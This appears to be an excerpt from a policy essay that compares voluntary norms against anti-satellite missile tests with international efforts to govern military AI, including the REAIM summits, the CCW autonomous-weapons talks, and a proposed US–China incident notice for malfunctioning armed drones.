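The other explanation is that the countries able to carry out these tests no longer needed them, because all four had already shown that their missiles worked. The Secure World Foundation, which supports the pledge, considers the missiles poor weapons because the victim would know at once who had fired, the debris would endanger the attacker's own satellites, and destroying one satellite achieves little against a network of hundreds. Jamming and cyberattacks avoid most of these drawbacks. China has also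 practiced close maneuvers between satellites that an American general compared to "dogfighting".

Five years without a test is too short to show whether the pledge has restrained states. Missiles destroyed four satellites between 2007 and 2021, or roughly one every four years. If such events happened at random at that rate, the chance of a five-year gap would be about one in four. Eleven years also passed between the American interception in 2008 and the Indian test in 2019, before any state had made the pledge.

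For now, the second explanation fits the evidence better. By the time of the pledge, China and the United States had each gone more than a decade without destroying a satellite, and Russia carried out its test despite the earlier voluntary rules. The criticism China received in 2007 may still have discouraged it from repeating its test, which would be an effect of a norm that predated the pledge.

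Better evidence could come from a country that wants to demonstrate a new missile and has never destroyed a satellite. If it aimed at an empty point in space, and records of the decision showed that officials were worried about foreign criticism, the norm would deserve some credit. Weapons in orbit offer another test because the pledge does not cover them. If states began to destroy satellites from orbit but still avoided ground-launched tests, the pledge would have changed their methods without protecting anyone from debris. If they avoided both, their interest in keeping orbits usable would be a more likely cause than the pledge. Another test is whether the next country to create a debris field faces any consequence beyond an unfavorable UN vote.

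A deeper difficulty in judging norms by whether they restrain anyone is how proposals are chosen. Dickey argues that a proposed norm must be feasible, meaning that states believe its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. This is sensible advice for diplomats, but it favors rules against things that states can easily do without. Such a rule will rarely stop a major power from doing something it badly wants to do, though it can still discourage newcomers from starting and make it more awkward for an established power to resume.

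The pledge also falls short of Rose's lesson that a multilateral norm needs all the major space powers. The United States announced it alone, and Russia and China then voted against the resolution. By the standard of consensus that Rose applied to "no first placement", the test pledge has failed too. But the United States could begin without anyone's permission, whereas Russia and China could block a report in the working group. Dickey thinks that a broader norm against creating debris could also gain enough support without Russia and China. But more pledges from countries that have never carried out a test would do little to reduce the danger. A pledge from India would matter more, since it has destroyed a satellite and abstained in 2022 instead of voting no.

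## Which lessons from space carry over to military AI

Governments have already tried voluntary norms for military AI, similar in form to those Rose recommended for space. In February 2023 the US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under its guidelines, governments should review new systems for compliance with the laws of war, test them, train their users and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia did not join, though more than 50 countries did, according to *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

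The State Department announced the declaration in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries endorsed that summit's closing document, and about as many endorsed the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 endorsed the one from the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States and China did not endorse it, and both sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul, according to Horowitz and Kahn in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

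The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A similar commitment appeared in the first version of the Political Declaration but not in the final text. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

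The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

| Agreement | Date | Supporters | United States | China |
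|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM document, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | No |
| REAIM document, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Human control of nuclear use | November 2024 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM document, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 | No | No |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

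The United States and China have become less involved in the large meetings but still make narrow agreements with each other. Rose argues that voluntary norms can survive a change of administration, but the record only partly supports him. The debris guidelines survived, while American support for REAIM had ended by its first summit under Trump.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. An expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement and adopted its report on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In November the convention's review conference had to decide whether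 to start negotiations.

A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters weakened the proposal during the last night. They first replaced "protocol" with "instrument", which can mean a non-binding text. When Russia still objected, they changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

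This was a small formal advance. The expert group's earlier mandate was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations (2025) meeting report. States have now agreed to work on the instrument itself, but not on whether it will be binding.

Russia's position on military AI is the reverse of its position on space, where it says only a treaty can solve the problem. The United States resisted binding rules in both cases. Governments seem to choose between treaties and norms partly based on whose weapons the rule would limit.

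### Where military AI resembles space

Any full comparison of military AI with space is an inference from Rose's work, not a report of his views.

Space technology and military AI are most alike in being dual use. The same AI model can draft a legal brief or write fraudulent emails, so, as with satellites, it is easier to agree on rules for particular acts than on a ban on the technology. The 2024 nuclear statement takes this approach by addressing a single decision, so nobody had to define AI to accept it.

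Both technologies also change faster than treaties do. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador at the November conference, whose government wanted a binding agreement. Rose saw the same problem as a reason to prefer political agreements. The AI record gives him some support, because every REAIM summit produced a document, while more than a decade of UN talks produced no binding one. But REAIM lost over 40 percent of its endorsers between its second and third summits, so agreements that governments can make quickly may also lose their support quickly.

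Companies matter in both fields, but their influence differs. Satellite operators can lose satellites if others ignore the debris rules, while AI companies decide what to sell. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to license them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Hiebert recounts in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and signed a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day. OpenAI set its own limit by offering its models only through the cloud, which its national security chief said would keep them out of the weapons themselves. Rose's advice to consult companies applies at least as well to military AI, but one company's refusal has little effect if the customer can go to another.

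The fear of miscalculation carries over most directly. An autonomous aircraft that strays across a border because of a software fault can look like an attack, just as a satellite failure can. The aircraft's owner knows about the fault, and the other side urgently needs to be told. This is the best reason to think that notifications and direct contacts, which helped in space, could also help with AI.

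### Where the comparison breaks down

Other countries can easily detect a destructive satellite test. But an armed drone can look the same from outside whether a person or its software picks the target, and an update can switch between the two overnight. Investigators trying to attribute a strike may therefore know whose drone hit a truck but not whether a person chose the truck. The drone's records might show who or what chose it, but they belong to the state under suspicion.

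Outsiders can still learn something about military AI from public documents. Hiebert describes a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, which found prototypes for piloting uncrewed combat vehicles, tracking ships and striking targets. Procurement requests can show what an army wants to buy, but not how much freedom its commanders will give the software in battle.

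A second difference is who suffers from carelessness. A state that scatters debris endangers its own satellites. Unsafe AI can likewise threaten its users, as when a drone cannot tell friend from foe. But if a drone mistakes a bus full of civilians for a troop transport, the passengers are harmed. Governments should therefore find it easier to agree that weapons must be reliable than to agree on whom they may attack.

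The UN draft of summer 2026 fits that expectation. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft's requirements for testing, predictability and human control. But the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer included a clause limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

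AI also has far more uses and users than anti-satellite missiles do. American forces reportedly used Claude in Iran for intelligence assessments, strike planning and battlefield simulations, and a rule on autonomous weapons would cover none of these if a person still gave the order to fire. The Red Cross expects armed groups and criminals to get autonomous weapons too. Rose's advice to win over all the major powers is still sound, but their agreement would solve less of the problem than it does in space.

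Nuclear decisions are a partial exception. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a norm of human control needs few participants. All nine also have reason to fear a launch by mistake. But compliance with this norm is the hardest to observe, because no government will let a rival inspect the computers that advise its leaders during a nuclear crisis.

### What an AI incident notice would need

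The US–China incident channel could become the nearest equivalent of the collision warnings that American trackers send to China. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, so it is hard to judge for now. A collision warning is useful because it concerns a well-defined event, arrives while the operator can still act, and contains facts the recipient may be able to check.

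Suppose an armed, uncrewed American patrol boat stops obeying commands after a software update. It is heading at 20 knots toward a Chinese coast guard ship 40 nautical miles away, so the Chinese captain has two hours at most to respond. A message reporting only an "AI incident" would alarm the captain without helping. The table compares a more useful notice with a collision warning.

| Information | Collision warning | Notice about the boat | Could China check it? |
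|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The satellite and the debris | The boat's type, markings and weapons | Partly, with cameras |
| Place and time | When and how closely they will pass | Position, course, speed and time of the fault | Yes, with radar |
| Danger | Chance of a collision | Remaining fuel, and whether the boat can fire without an order | Mostly not |
| Cause | The known motion of both objects | A fault, not an order to attack | No |
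| Recipient's options | Move the satellite | Keep away, or disable the boat | Yes, by acting on them |
| Sender's next steps | Send updated predictions | Recall other boats with the same software | Yes, by watching them return |

The captain most needs to know the cause, but that is also the hardest thing to confirm. A government planning an attack could send the same notice to make the ship hold its fire. The United States could make its explanation more believable by giving China permission to disable the boat and recalling the other boats. Neither step would prove that there was a fault, but both would put a government that meant to attack at a disadvantage.

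The notice would also reveal to a rival that an American weapon has a defect, a drawback that collision warnings mostly don't have. The Navy might prefer to stay silent and hope to regain control. Leaving out the technical details would help, since the captain only needs to know what the boat may do.

The two governments would have to decide in advance what triggers a notice. They could require one whenever an armed vehicle leaves its operators' control within a set distance of the other side's forces. That rule would avoid arguments over what counts as AI, much as the 2022 test pledge avoided defining a space weapon. The governments would also need officers on duty to answer notices, because two navies trying to stop the same boat have to talk, while a satellite operator can act on a warning without replying.

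The method works less well for a fault inside a command center. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and the United States put its bombers on alert, China might see the bombers but not the error, and might have only minutes to decide what the alert meant. China would have little basis for believing a U.S. notice blaming the error, because the only evidence it could see would be the bombers' return to normal.

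### Norms first, a treaty, or neither

Supporters of voluntary norms disagree about who should lead. CNAS wanted the United States to lead because habits formed now could shape how militaries use AI for decades, and Washington could use its position to pressure Beijing. The article described the Biden administration's work as largely nonpartisan and easy for Trump to continue, which soon looked optimistic. In January 2026 a Pentagon memo called for removing bureaucratic barriers to AI and for using AI agents in tasks up to "kill chain execution", the process of finding and striking a target. A month later the United States declined to endorse the REAIM document.

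Horowitz and Kahn looked instead to middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain, which have hosted or co-hosted the REAIM summits. They urged such countries to carry on without worrying about how much the United States and China take part. They argued that militaries want to learn how to use AI safely, but many are fielding it under patchy rules or none, with little chance to learn from one another. REAIM could also take over some of the training and advice that the Political Declaration used to provide.

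This goes against Rose's lesson that multilateral norms need all the major powers, but whether that is a problem depends on the norm. A country that learns to test its drones properly benefits even if China does not do the same. It also has practices to change, unlike most of the countries that joined the anti-satellite test pledge. A promise never to let software choose human targets is harder to keep alone, because a government may fear losing to an enemy that made no such promise.

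Advocates of a treaty think voluntary norms are too weak for weapons that could kill civilians. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and limiting the targets, location, timing and duration of use for the rest. These are mostly rules about behavior, so a treaty need not repeat the Russian–Chinese space draft's attempt to ban a poorly defined class of hardware. The ICRC adds that binding rules would give developers clarity and spare them costly redesigns.

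Its preferred precedent is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned the weapons before they were widely used. The comparison is encouraging but not very close. Armies had other ways to do what a blinding laser does, whereas autonomy could keep drones working when an enemy jams their radio links. The Red Cross also writes that autonomous weapons are already "here" and spreading fast, so it may soon be too late to act early, if it isn't already.

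The other obstacle is the need for consensus, which lets any one party block a treaty. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, counts 130 countries in favor of binding rules and describes a way around the veto. Any party to the CCW can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority agrees, currently 65 parties, the UN must convene a negotiating conference. Sixty-six parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, which would be just enough if all of them also supported this route.

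After the November conference, ICRC (2026) renewed its call for binding rules, and Løvold concluded that states serious about them would have to negotiate elsewhere. Governments had already negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. That treaty still changed what many armies did, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it after Russia invaded Ukraine. A treaty without the leading military powers can therefore lose members when those powers become more threatening, much as a voluntary norm can.

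Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject both approaches in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that China would use an agreement to slow the United States while it caught up, and would cheat while American courts held American companies to the rules. They think inspectors could not detect the cheating, because switching a model from civilian to military use leaves no visible trace. They recommend that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them and access to cloud computing. Claude produced most of the article's middle section, which contains the argument about inspection, according to a footnote in the article.

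The point about inspection is a strong argument against capping what AI models can do, but a weaker one for relying on export controls alone, because those also depend on detecting evasion. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and Chinese entities that sought the same chips through cloud services. They say export controls could preserve the advantage for five to ten years, but that ten years would require better enforcement.

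Their explanation of China's motives is only partly convincing. Air Force Secretary Meink's account of American restraint in space would support it. But China did not endorse the 2024 REAIM document, which the United States had accepted. If Beijing saw AI agreements mainly as a way to restrain Washington, it had good reason to endorse that document. China may have expected little from a text that nobody could enforce.

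Dodge and Hochberg also predict that China will join an agreement only if it expects an advantage over others. The collision warnings suggest that a benefit to China may be enough, since China wanted them even though they also helped the United States. A notice about a runaway boat could likewise help both sides, without requiring either to limit its AI or open its software to inspection.
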